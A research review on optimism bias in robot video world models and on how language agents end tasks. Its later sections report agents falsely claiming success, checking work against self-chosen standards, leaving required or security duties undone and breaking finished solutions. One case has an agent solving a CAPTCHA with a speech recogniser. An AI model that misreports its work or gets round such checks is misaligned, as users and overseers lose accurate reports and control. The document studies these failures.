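Developers use video models to test policies without running a robot, to choose between plans and to generate extra training data. All three uses require the model to tell good actions from bad ones. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. The object stays on the table, but because the movement closely resembles a successful grasp, a model trained mostly on successes may predict that the object rises with the gripper.

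Researchers call a video model optimistic when it tends to predict success for actions that fail. A developer who tests policies in an optimistic model will overrate the clumsy ones. Planning with such a model is riskier still, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and some of the best predictions will be errors.

### Measuring optimism

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. They started from recordings of successful tasks, kept the opening scene and altered the robot's actions in one of six ways: it gripped too weakly, let go too early, opened its hand before its arm arrived, shook, tilted its wrist or overshot the object. For the early release, they cut the hand commands to 2% of their normal size during the middle of the task.

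The tests covered 12 versions of current models. Six received the altered motor commands as numbers, and six received a description in words, such as a robot trying to lift an apple with 0.1 newton of grip force. Another model then compared late frames from the normal and altered predictions. If the object was in the same place in both, the case counted as optimistic.

By this measure, optimism ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine of the 12 models were above 50%. The average was 78% for models given motor commands and 48% for those given text. The text often states the failure outright, which probably explains part of the difference.

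DreamDojo is a robot world model that learned from human video. Further training on successful demonstrations raised the smaller version's optimism from 51.3% to 76.9%, and the share of tasks it completed under normal actions from 14% to 92%. The larger version's optimism was 87.2% both before and after the same training.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such models combine two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

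The first factor is what usually happens in a scene like this, and the second adjusts for the particular action. If nearly all the training videos show success, the first factor strongly favours success, and a weak second factor can't overcome it.

The MiraBench percentages are uncertain because Yang and colleagues assumed that every altered action would fail and did not carry the actions out. When Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator for *World Models Dream of Success*, 1,196 of their 1,680 runs still succeeded. They used a different robot and different strengths of alteration, so their success rate does not apply directly to MiraBench, but some of the predictions MiraBench counted as "optimistic" may have been correct. One of its text prompts, for the tilted wrist, even describes the robot placing the apple in the crate.

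The scoring also counts any two matching videos as optimism, including two failures. Before further training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks under normal actions, yet its normal and altered videos matched in 87.2% of cases. Most of those matches were probably pairs of failures. A model like that is useless for choosing between actions because its predictions largely don't depend on them, not because it is too optimistic.

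### One action for each scene

Xu and colleagues explain how a model can fit its training data perfectly while ignoring actions. Suppose the data contain only one action for each scene. Let f(x, a) be a model's prediction of success for scene x and action a, and let π(x) be the action recorded in scene x. Now define a second model:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

This model predicts from the scene alone. It makes the same prediction as f on every recorded example, so the two have the same training loss. If every recorded attempt to lift a cup uses a good grasp, a model can learn to predict that a cup on a table will end up in the air whatever the gripper does. The training loss does not determine what the model predicts for unrecorded actions, just as it does not determine what a cloned policy does in unrecorded states.

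A second action in the same scene, with the opposite outcome, changes this. A model that looks only at the scene has to give both actions the same chance of success. Its best choice is 50%, which costs ln 2 in log loss for each action, or about 1.39 for the pair. A model that uses the action can do better. If its log-odds of success for the two actions differ by Δ, its loss on the pair can be as low as:

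2 ln(1 + e^(−Δ/2))

This equals 1.39 when Δ is 0 and about 0.013 when Δ is 10. If a data set of n examples contains m such pairs, ignoring the action adds at least (2m/n) ln 2 to the average loss that a scene-only model could otherwise reach. A few pairs in a very large data set therefore do little to train a model to use the action.

The argument shows that a model could ignore actions without doing worse in training, but Xu and colleagues note that it does not show that models actually do. Real models may not, because networks carry over what they learn between similar scenes, and no two demonstrations are exactly alike. Still, the argument suggests that adding failures to the training data may not be enough. If the failures come from different scenes than the successes, a model can learn which scenes tend to go badly and still ignore the action.

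### Altered demonstrations

Xu and colleagues created the missing pairs from successful demonstrations. They kept the actions up to a chosen moment and altered the rest, using MiraBench's six methods at several strengths, then carried out each altered sequence and recorded what happened. They trained existing models further on a mix of these recordings and the original data, without changing the networks or the loss. They call the method CureWM.

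The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that generates robot actions, future images and a value. The added data were 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO benchmark's four groups of simulated tasks. A comparison model received the same amount of further training on the original data alone.

Xu and colleagues treated a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. Optimism is the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less. AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action has a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Each cell of the table gives the comparison model's result first and CureWM's second.

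| Tasks | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the comparison model did not distinguish successful actions from failing ones, giving them average values of 0.605 and 0.602. CureWM gave them 0.582 and 0.300, so nearly all of the change was on the failing actions. The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs; the worst gave 43.0%, and the average was 37.9%. The improvements on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object were smaller, but CureWM had no altered demonstrations from those tasks.

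### Optimism and pessimism

The LIBERO-10 row shows why a low optimism score can mislead. Both models rated only 2.5% of failing actions as successes, but they also rated about 99% of successful actions as failures. A program that always answered "failure" would score slightly better on optimism, even though it couldn't tell successful actions from failing ones.

These scores may be low partly because of how Cosmos Policy learns its values. The target value shrinks by 1% for each step remaining before success, so it drops below 0.5 when success is more than 69 steps away, and the LIBERO-10 tasks are long. But a different cut-off would not fix this, because an AUROC of 0.49 means the model's values hardly separate success from failure at any cut-off.

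Xu and colleagues also deliberately trained a pessimistic model, using the same altered demonstrations but labelling all of them as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, this model's optimism was 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%, but its average value for successful actions fell to 0.147. On new failures, its optimism was 57.9%, almost twice CureWM's. The method therefore depends on checking what each altered action really did, and a benchmark that assumed failure without checking would not have revealed the problem.

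### Whether any failures will do

The original LIBERO data included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, so a complete absence of failures cannot explain the model's optimism. Showing the model those same failures more often lowered its optimism only slightly, to 78.3%.

New failures helped somewhat more. Xu and colleagues ran the robot policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. The two training sets had the same number of failures from each task and the same successful recordings. Optimism fell to 66.9% with the policy's own failures and to 46.9% with the altered demonstrations. The gap between the average values of successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second.

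This fits the argument about pairs. An altered demonstration matches a successful one up to the change, whereas none of the policy's failures began with exactly the same action as a success from the same starting position. But the comparison also favoured the altered demonstrations, because the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration. Testing on the policy's own failures might have given a different ranking.

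A model could also predict success less often just by learning that jerky or tilted movements usually fail. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures with the same kind and strength of alteration. The average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model had learned more than that association. The improvement varied with the kind of alteration. For weak grips, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 with almost no extra false alarms. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms nearly doubled, from 35.0% to 68.4%. It did not improve for shaking arms.

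When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training, optimism about that kind still fell for weak grips and early releases. For tilted wrists, it rose from 57.6% to 69.7% on one of the two test sets. A developer using this method would therefore need to anticipate most of the ways a robot can fail.

The values also improved more than the videos. On one set of 231 failures, the share given a high value fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share whose predicted video looked more like success than failure fell from 55.8% to 45.0%. For tilted wrists, 81.6% of the videos still looked like success, but 24.5% of the values were high. The same model could evidently give an action a low value and generate a video in which it worked.

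### Tests on a real robot arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ctrl-World, a video world model, and a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. For each failing action, they measured whether the predicted final image was closer to the recorded failure or to the recorded success from the same starting point. A model trained further on successes alone predicted a final image closer to the success for 27 of 30 failures, compared with 10 of 30 for CureWM.

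Three human raters watched predictions for 15 of the failing actions without knowing which model had made them. They classed 8 of the 15 as successes for the model before repair and none for CureWM. By the distance measure, the counts for the same videos were 13 and 6, so it seems to overstate how often the models predict success, though both methods show a drop after repair.

The samples are small, and CureWM trained on 145 different recordings while the comparison model trained on 31. Successful alterations alone did not produce the effect. With 24 of them added to its data, the comparison model still predicted success for all 15 failures in the first evaluation. Training on altered cup demonstrations also gave no benefit on a new task, in which the arm had to pick up a coloured cube.

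### What failed grasps and steady holding teach

A prediction of success or failure leaves out how the object moves. A missed grasp can push a bottle aside, tip it over or leave it alone, and a robot that wants to try again needs to know which. To measure how well video models predict this motion, Zhao and colleagues took successful simulated grasps and changed the gripper's position, angle or moment of closing. They then tracked points on the object and the gripper through each model's predicted video. The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between the predicted and true positions. The first row is a baseline that only repeats the opening frame.

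| Model | Object error | Gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first frame | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 6.32 |

On object motion, the best of the five models beat the copy by only 10.4%, and two did worse than the copy. Cosmos3 Nano's gripper error was 38% lower than the copy's, but its object error was only 3% lower, so it had largely learned where the robot goes but very little about how the robot affects objects.

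Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs of different actions, with both actions in a pair starting from the same opening frame, and measured the error in the predicted difference between the two futures. Using a copy of the first frame as the prediction for both futures, which always predicts no difference, gave an error of 6.06 on their scale. Cosmos3 Nano did worse, with an error of 7.35, because its two videos differed in the wrong ways.

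Further training on the researchers' simulated grasps, about half of the clips from failed attempts, reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. The object and the point of contact occupy a small part of the image, so they have little weight in an ordinary loss averaged over the whole picture. The researchers therefore added one loss term for those regions and another that trains the network to follow the same point on an object's surface from frame to frame. These terms lowered the error further to 6.51, so most of the gain came from the data. On the paired actions, the error fell from 7.35 to 4.17. DreamDojo's gripper error also fell, but its object error rose from 9.57 to 11.81 with the new data and was still 11.62 with the added terms.

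The lack of failures in its training videos is probably only part of the reason Cosmos3 Nano did poorly at first. Before the extra training, its object error was 9.44 on clips related to failure, not much higher than the 8.67 on other clips. The full method reduced the error by 21% on the failure clips and 37% on the others. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to the simulator's images and robot.

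Zhao and colleagues trained four versions of Cosmos3 Nano to find out what each kind of training clip contributes. The first version's clips all showed a gripper holding an object securely. For the other three, half of the clips showed failed contact, with the gripper partly closed for one version, open for another and a mixture of the two for the third. The table gives the object error of each version on three kinds of test clip.

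| Training clips | Failed contact, gripper partly closed | Failed contact, gripper open | Secure holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| Holding and partly closed | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Holding and open | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Holding and both | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

A securely held object stays in the same position relative to the gripper as the gripper moves. A model that doesn't learn this will predict that objects drift or slip out of the gripper. But a model trained only on holding clips gets no examples of an object that slides, tips or stays behind when the gripper touches it. Failed grasps show a wide variety of these responses, which depend on where the gripper touches the object and which way the gripper is moving. Replacing half of the holding clips with failures reduced the error on failed contact by up to 18% but slightly increased the error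 on holding. The best mixture therefore depends on what the model is for, and a data set made up entirely of failures would probably also lack examples the model needs.

Both of these methods need a recording of what happened after each altered action. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, propose a method that doesn't, so no robot has to carry out the altered actions. Their model generates several videos for an altered action, and reinforcement learning rewards those in which the robot follows the action and the physics looks plausible. However, a near miss and a successful grasp can both look plausible, and these rewards include no check on which would really have happened.

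### Nearly identical scenes with different endings

The outcome of an action can also depend on a small detail of the scene. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models use such details. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures in which a small change reverses what happens next. In one pair, a box sits at the edge of a desk, but only one picture shows it far enough over the edge to fall. The models were given a picture and a neutral description of the possible outcomes, but no robot actions, and generated a video. Two other models judged which outcome each video showed.

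A pair counted as correct only if both videos had the right ending, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 11 video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 18.3%. It solved 31.3% of the pairs based on real scenes, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs.

A model that always predicts the same ending for both pictures in a pair scores zero, even though it is right about one of them. A score below chance therefore does not mean that a model's individual predictions are worse than random guesses. When the judges could clearly tell how both videos ended, the models gave the same ending for 72% of the real pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. Unclear videos also counted as wrong, which lowered the scores further.

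When the video models changed their predictions, the changes had little to do with the physics. Luo and colleagues moved objects in equal steps, only one of which crossed the point where the outcome changes. The video models changed their predicted outcome about as often on the other steps as on that one. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and answers in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed that point and 15% of the others.

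The Flip Test changes the scene instead of the action, and scores whether the predicted ending is correct, regardless of whether it would count as a success. It therefore measures the same kind of insensitivity as the paired actions do, rather than optimism.

When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved as well. These models can draw a box falling off a desk, so their errors probably aren't explained by having seen too few examples of falls and collapses. The warnings in *Dreaming in Distribution* had a similar effect on one of its four video models.

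The pictures also contain enough information to tell whether the action will succeed. A vision-language model solved 87.3% of the real pairs. When it could write code to measure distances in the picture, it solved 93.3% of them and got more than 99% of a separate set of simulated pictures right. Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the scene's state and secondarily at drawing the result.

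This conclusion goes a little further than the experiments, which show only that the box's exact position has almost no influence on the finished video. The network may not encode the position at all, or it may encode it without using it. Telling these apart would require probes of the network's internal activations.

The data may still be the underlying cause. Ordinary video rarely includes two scenes that look the same and end differently, so a model can reach a low loss by predicting the usual ending for each type of scene. If so, the training data lacks comparisons between a box that falls and an almost identical one that stays. Training a video model on thousands of such pairs and testing it on new kinds of scene would help show whether this is the cause. Luo and colleagues did not try this, but they found that larger models, newer versions and models built for physical tasks were hardly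 better, which suggests that more training of the usual kind will not solve the problem soon.

### From better predictions to better actions

Even a model that predicts failures correctly may not make a robot more successful. On LIBERO, the robot succeeded in 96.8% of tasks with the comparison model and 96.6% with CureWM. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, brief training on altered grasps made the model's values more sensitive to changes in the action, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

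One reason is that Cosmos Policy generates the robot's actions as well as predicting their results, so training it on failed attempts can teach it to repeat the failed movements. When Xu and colleagues excluded those movements from the part of the loss that trains actions, successes rose to 20 of 30 on the drawer and from 23 to all 30 on closing a double door. Longer training without this change also recovered most of the lost performance. But using the model's values to choose among several candidate actions gave no clear improvement.

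*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that generates a video of the near future together with the robot's movements. The controller carries out the movements in chunks, and no separate step checks whether the predicted video shows success. In principle, the policy could generate an accurate video of a missed grasp and still carry out the movements that miss.

As in Cowling's experiments, held-out loss was a poor predictor of success. Two policies that started from different pretrained models had nearly equal held-out losses, 1.51 and 1.56, but their average success rates in simulated tasks differed by 5.4 percentage points.

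In WorldGuide, Liu and colleagues train a predictor on successful and failed attempts, then train it further to distinguish successes from failures that look similar. While training the robot's policy, they reward it for actions whose predicted results are close to those of a successful demonstration. They can discard the predictor afterward, so it doesn't slow the finished robot. The policy succeeded in 98.4% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 97.2% for VLA-JEPA, a related method whose predictor learned only from expert demonstrations. The two systems also differ in other ways, including size, and both score close to the maximum, so this comparison cannot show how much training on failures contributed.

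## Agents at the end of a task: false reports and unfinished duties

A demonstration ends when someone stops recording, but a language agent has to decide for itself when its work is finished. An agent framework is the program that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls, and in many frameworks the model's own output ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 frameworks. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run ends when the model writes an answer of the expected type without calling a tool. Others, such as smolagents, give the model a tool for submitting its final answer. Many frameworks also limit the number of turns or the budget, but an agent that reaches a limit may not have finished.

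An agent can stop before the task is done. It can report that the task is done when the system's state shows otherwise, which is called false success. It can finish the main job but leave a smaller required one undone, such as sending a message or deleting a temporary password. It can also keep working after everything is finished. One run can contain several of these failures, since an agent that stops early often says it has finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies stopping early and continuing past completion as separate faults in how an agent controls its run.

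### Stopping early

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project alone. After four turns and about 65 seconds, the model had written a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then announced "Stopping", said it was ready for the next instruction and ended the run. It had not written or run any experiment, and it scored zero. The model may have treated the project as a conversation in which a person reads each reply and says what to do next.

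On longer tasks, agents often stop with hours to spare. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two benchmarks that give agents a long time to improve a piece of work and count only the best version. On AutoLab, seven models had 2 to 12 hours for each of 36 research-engineering tasks. Agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after a median of 32% of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53% of the time allowed.

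These agents tended to stop just after handing in a version of their work, even if it was no better than an earlier one, and not because they had run out of improvements to make. On AutoLab, the last version before stopping was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other versions from the same runs. An agent's score at that moment did not predict whether it would stop. In their final messages, 86.7% of the AutoLab agents that stopped said the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only about a tenth of runs.

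To estimate how many points agents lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues looked at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Many of these tasks have no natural end, though, because an agent can usually make a program a little faster. Stopping early here means leaving useful time unused, which is a milder fault than leaving a requirement unmet.

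*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that did have requirements, starting them from a saved point where some of the work was missing but could still be done. In 40 of 66 runs, an ordinary control system stopped and claimed completion without enough evidence. The paper's own method, which makes stopping depend on evidence that the task is complete, had no such failures in 66 runs, though the paper notes that this improvement involved a tradeoff.

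An agent can also be right to stop before the task is finished. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the same models in several frameworks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. Two frameworks ended the run there, and the grader gave those runs zero. A third, openJiuwen, twice sent a standard message telling the model to continue. The model then installed a speech recogniser, used it to solve the audio version of the test, and earned full marks. Li and colleagues note that the rules for a deployed agent may favour handing such steps back to the user.

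### Reporting success when the task has failed

An airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this as an example of false success. If an agent crashes or admits failure, the customer knows to try again, but a false report may go unnoticed until the refund fails to arrive.

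Advani measured how often agents falsely claim success in 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program had graded each run by comparing the final state of the system with what the task required. The agents failed 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of them, or about 36%. Customers therefore received a false report of success in about 6% of all runs.

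| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

Only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work can presumably say so before the agent closes the case. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the others in other respects.

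Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages of failed runs for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" counted as claims of success, and those such as "unable" counted as honest failure. Another 361 failures matched both lists or neither. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. But the search does not check which claim was false. If an agent truthfully reports a refund but forgets to change the customer's address, the search could label the run a false success, even though the agent's real fault was missing a duty.

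False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani also found false success in AppWorld, where agents write programs to operate email, payment and music apps. It made up 75.8% of failures there, but this figure is not a measure of current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all much older than those on the tau2-bench leaderboard. Advani also had to exclude runs that ended without a recorded status, as well as two of the four agent designs, because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. However, unlike the tau2-bench labels, the AppWorld labels do not depend on how an agent phrases its last message, because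 agents record success or failure in a database field.

A newer model showed the same problem on harder tasks. Li and colleagues read all 45 runs in which Kimi K3, working in openJiuwen, failed a task from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. Ten of the runs ended without a final report. In the other 35, the agent reported that it had verified every requirement. Kimi K3 passed the remaining 18 of the 63 tasks. Even if it made the same claim in all 18 of those runs, 35 of the 53 claims, or 66%, would have been wrong.

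In one of the 35, an agent reached a false conclusion after a great deal of checking. It had to design a chip for an 8-bit games console, and the chip's picture had to match a reference exactly. The agent did not have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's picture with that. Real repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. To remove the rest, the agent compared frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its model. It found no difference and took this as proof that the chip was correct. When openJiuwen asked it to check all the requirements again, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

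Kimi K3 was able to do the work, since it passed this task in another framework by fixing the remaining fault in the chip. In openJiuwen, it had a measurement to support its report, but it had chosen the measurement itself, and nothing in the run could show that the choice was wrong. In three of the other failed runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as its test program, and the grader then failed the work on that point. Requests to check again led to extra tests but did not decide the outcome of any run that Li and colleagues compared in detail. Repeating a faulty test adds little, and models also have difficulty correcting their own errors.

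### Small duties left undone

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests that each involve several phones, computers and smart-home devices. An agent might have to read an appointment on a phone, update a spreadsheet on a computer and leave a note on a second phone. A task counts as done only if every part is right. Five agent systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, completed between 9.5% and 12.5% of the tasks.

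The agent wrongly declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and reached the limit on steps or time in the other 41.7%. Since nearly all runs failed, about half of all runs ended with a wrong declaration. For GPT-5.5, the share was about two thirds.

In some of these runs, the agent finished the most prominent item, such as a spreadsheet or data file, but never sent the message or wrote the note that the user had also asked for. The highest share was in the fifth system, UFO³, where such omissions made up 20.4% of wrong declarations, even though it divides each request into smaller jobs for separate device agents. Sometimes its planner left a required item out of the plan. In other cases, a device agent reported that it had not produced the result but still signalled that it had finished, and the planner counted the job as done.

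In 45.1% of wrong declarations, the required file, record or device setting existed, but its contents were wrong. This was more common than omitting a whole duty. In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on every kind of device involved but left conditions unmet on at least two of them. In 19.7% of GPT-5.5's wrong declarations, the agent clicked "Save" or "Send" and finished without checking that the file or message existed. A person watching the agent would probably have thought that it had completed the task.

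In DevicesWorld, the user asks for every item, but other duties come with the job even if nobody mentions them. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study "unfulfilled obligations", which are actions that safety requires but that an agent has not taken by the time it stops. In one run they trace, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to add a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a program for managing backups. It changed the login code, ran the relevant tests and stopped when they passed. It had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

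To find out how common such omissions are, Feng and colleagues used SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. They considered only runs that produced working code. For each of these that failed the security tests, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the cause as a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both. The table gives percentages of all runs with working code.

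| Model | Failed security tests | Forbidden action | Unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

Some faults fit both labels. A programmer who stores passwords in plain text has done something forbidden, but has also failed to encrypt them. The split between the labels therefore depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol described each fault. The total is more reliable because it comes from tests.

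### Missing features and true clean-up

The missing session check is part of the feature the agent was building, whereas clean-up requires the agent to undo something it did along the way. Feng and colleagues' examples include deleting a secret key after use, deleting an unencrypted copy of a customer database, and closing a debugging connection that gives other programs access to private records. The first is an illustration, and the other two come from scenarios that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote as training data. The researchers did not observe agents forgetting any of these steps.

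The 56.9% probably includes little clean-up of this kind. SusVibes looks for weaknesses in the finished code, and a temporary file left elsewhere would not normally cause its tests to fail. Feng and colleagues also collected 339 unfulfilled obligations from 120 real runs, which two experienced engineers reviewed. About 27% of these concerned exposed data, but that category combines leftover data with poor access controls. The researchers selected the runs because they contained unfulfilled obligations, so the runs do not show how often agents forget to clean up.

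Developers have evidently met the problem in practice. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose instructions require it to delete every temporary file before finishing, then list the folder to confirm that the files are gone. According to the paper, the files otherwise pile up in the user's project. The instructions also forbid the assistant to finish after a failed check, because a model may dismiss the failure as minor or unrelated. The paper does not report how often the assistant forgets to delete files.

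*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures a related kind of clean-up more directly. The researchers took current versions of 34 open-source Python projects and put back old code that the projects' developers had since deleted, which broke working features. An agent had to find and remove the old code, on average 257 lines across 16 files, without damaging anything else.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, removed an average of 76.2% of the obsolete lines, but every test passed afterwards in only 23% of the 200 clean-up tasks. All seven models also broke working features in some runs. In one, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. The test passed, but a feature that called the method stopped working. As with the console chip, the agent had checked its work against the wrong standard. However,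 the agents were cleaning up other people's old code, and deciding what to remove took more skill than deleting their own temporary files would.

### Carrying on after the task is done

*OptionWorld* (2026) tests models as personal assistants over up to 60 simulated days. In one run, a Gemini model carried out an authorised operation on day 6 and received confirmation on day 7 that it was complete. It then tried to reuse the authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. Across 33 runs, the simulation rejected 106 such repeat attempts, involving 69 operations. Gemini accounted for 59 of these operations. The benchmark still scored 40 of the 69 operations as successes, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The repeats did no damage because the simulation rejected them, but a payment system that accepted the same instruction twice might send the money twice.

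Most of what agents do after finishing a task is less strange. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of a coding agent's run and later tested each version to find when the agent had first solved the problem. On one set of Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder typically reached a correct solution at step 30 and stopped at step 48. In the main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. The figures were similar for two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (54%) and GPT-6 Luna (36%).

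The agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps checking their work, and many of the rest reading files. This is reasonable, since they could not see the tests that would decide their score, and a programmer would also test a fix before handing it in. The extra steps usually just take more time and money, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, the agent later broke it and handed in a wrong one. In another 3% to 31%, the agent broke the solution and then repaired it.

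An agent that cannot see how others will judge its work has to guess when the work is good enough, so it can stop too early or carry on too long. More checking helps if the agent checks the right thing. The console chip and the deleted method are examples of what can happen when it doesn't.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that training data often omits the last steps of a task. A tutorial usually ends when the program runs. Published code does not show the scratch files its author deleted or the message the author sent to a colleague afterwards. A model that imitates such records may stop where they stop. It may also learn to close with a confident report, because people seldom publish accounts of jobs they wrongly believed they had finished. The AutoLab agents' habit of stopping just after handing in their work fits this explanation.

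Rewards could produce the same behaviour. Suppose that reinforcement learning gives an agent 1 point if the main result passes a test and 0 otherwise. Deleting a temporary file then earns nothing, and it costs time that the agent could have spent on the main result. False reports are similar. Let p be the chance that a grader accepts a failed run that ends with a claim of success, and q the chance that it accepts one that ends with an honest admission. An agent that has already failed changes its expected reward by claiming success, by an amount equal to:

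p − q

If the grader is a program that checks only the state of the system, p and q are both 0, so the reward doesn't favour honesty. If the grader is a language model that reads the run, p may be larger than q. Advani asked language models to judge finished runs and found that confident closing messages swayed them, whatever the outcome. When shown two failed runs, one falsely reported as a success and one honestly reported as a failure, the judges rated the honest one as more likely to have failed in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. Training against such a judge would reward false reports. Advani did not examine how the tested models had been trained, so this cause is possible but not demonstrated.

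The third explanation is that users do not say what they want. Someone who asks for a repaired program may or may not want the agent to delete old code as well, and an agent that leaves the code alone may be following the request as written. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Duties that agents should omit most | Effect of stating the duty in the request | Change in training that should help |
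|---|---|---|---|
| Records leave out follow-through | Those that people rarely record | Helps if the model knows from other sources how to do it | Examples that include the duty |
| Rewards check only the main result | Those that graders ignore, even if people often record them | May help, but habits from training can persist | A grader that checks the duty |
| Instructions are vague | Those that the user does not mention | Removes most of the problem | None needed |

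### Comparing the explanations with the evidence

In the clearest experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave three models the same 40 clean-up tasks with different wording. When the instructions did not explicitly ask for clean-up, the share of obsolete lines that the models removed fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points. Even when the instructions did ask, the models left between 30% and 50% of the lines in place.

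Vague instructions also cannot explain the missing messages and notes in DevicesWorld, because the user had asked for them. They do not fully explain the console chip either, because the request said the picture had to match exactly, but the agent did not have the reference picture.

Reminding an agent to be careful gives it little information. Feng and colleagues waited until an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B tried to finish, then asked it to check again for security problems. The share of 186 tasks on which its code both worked and passed the security tests rose from 6.5% to 8.1%. When another model listed specific missing actions, the share rose to as much as 15.1%, so the agent could carry out some of the missing duties once told what they were. Vague instructions could explain this result, but the agent may also have seen too few examples of such duties to think of them.

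Some omitted duties are well documented, which is a problem for the missing-records explanation. Security guides explain how to make sessions expire, and sending a message is a familiar step. However, a model may know about a step without having seen people take it at the right moment. It could have read about expired sessions, for example, and still have seen few examples of a programmer adding the check while building a login page. Similarly, in the car-wash questions, models had the relevant fact but did not change their plan to account for it.

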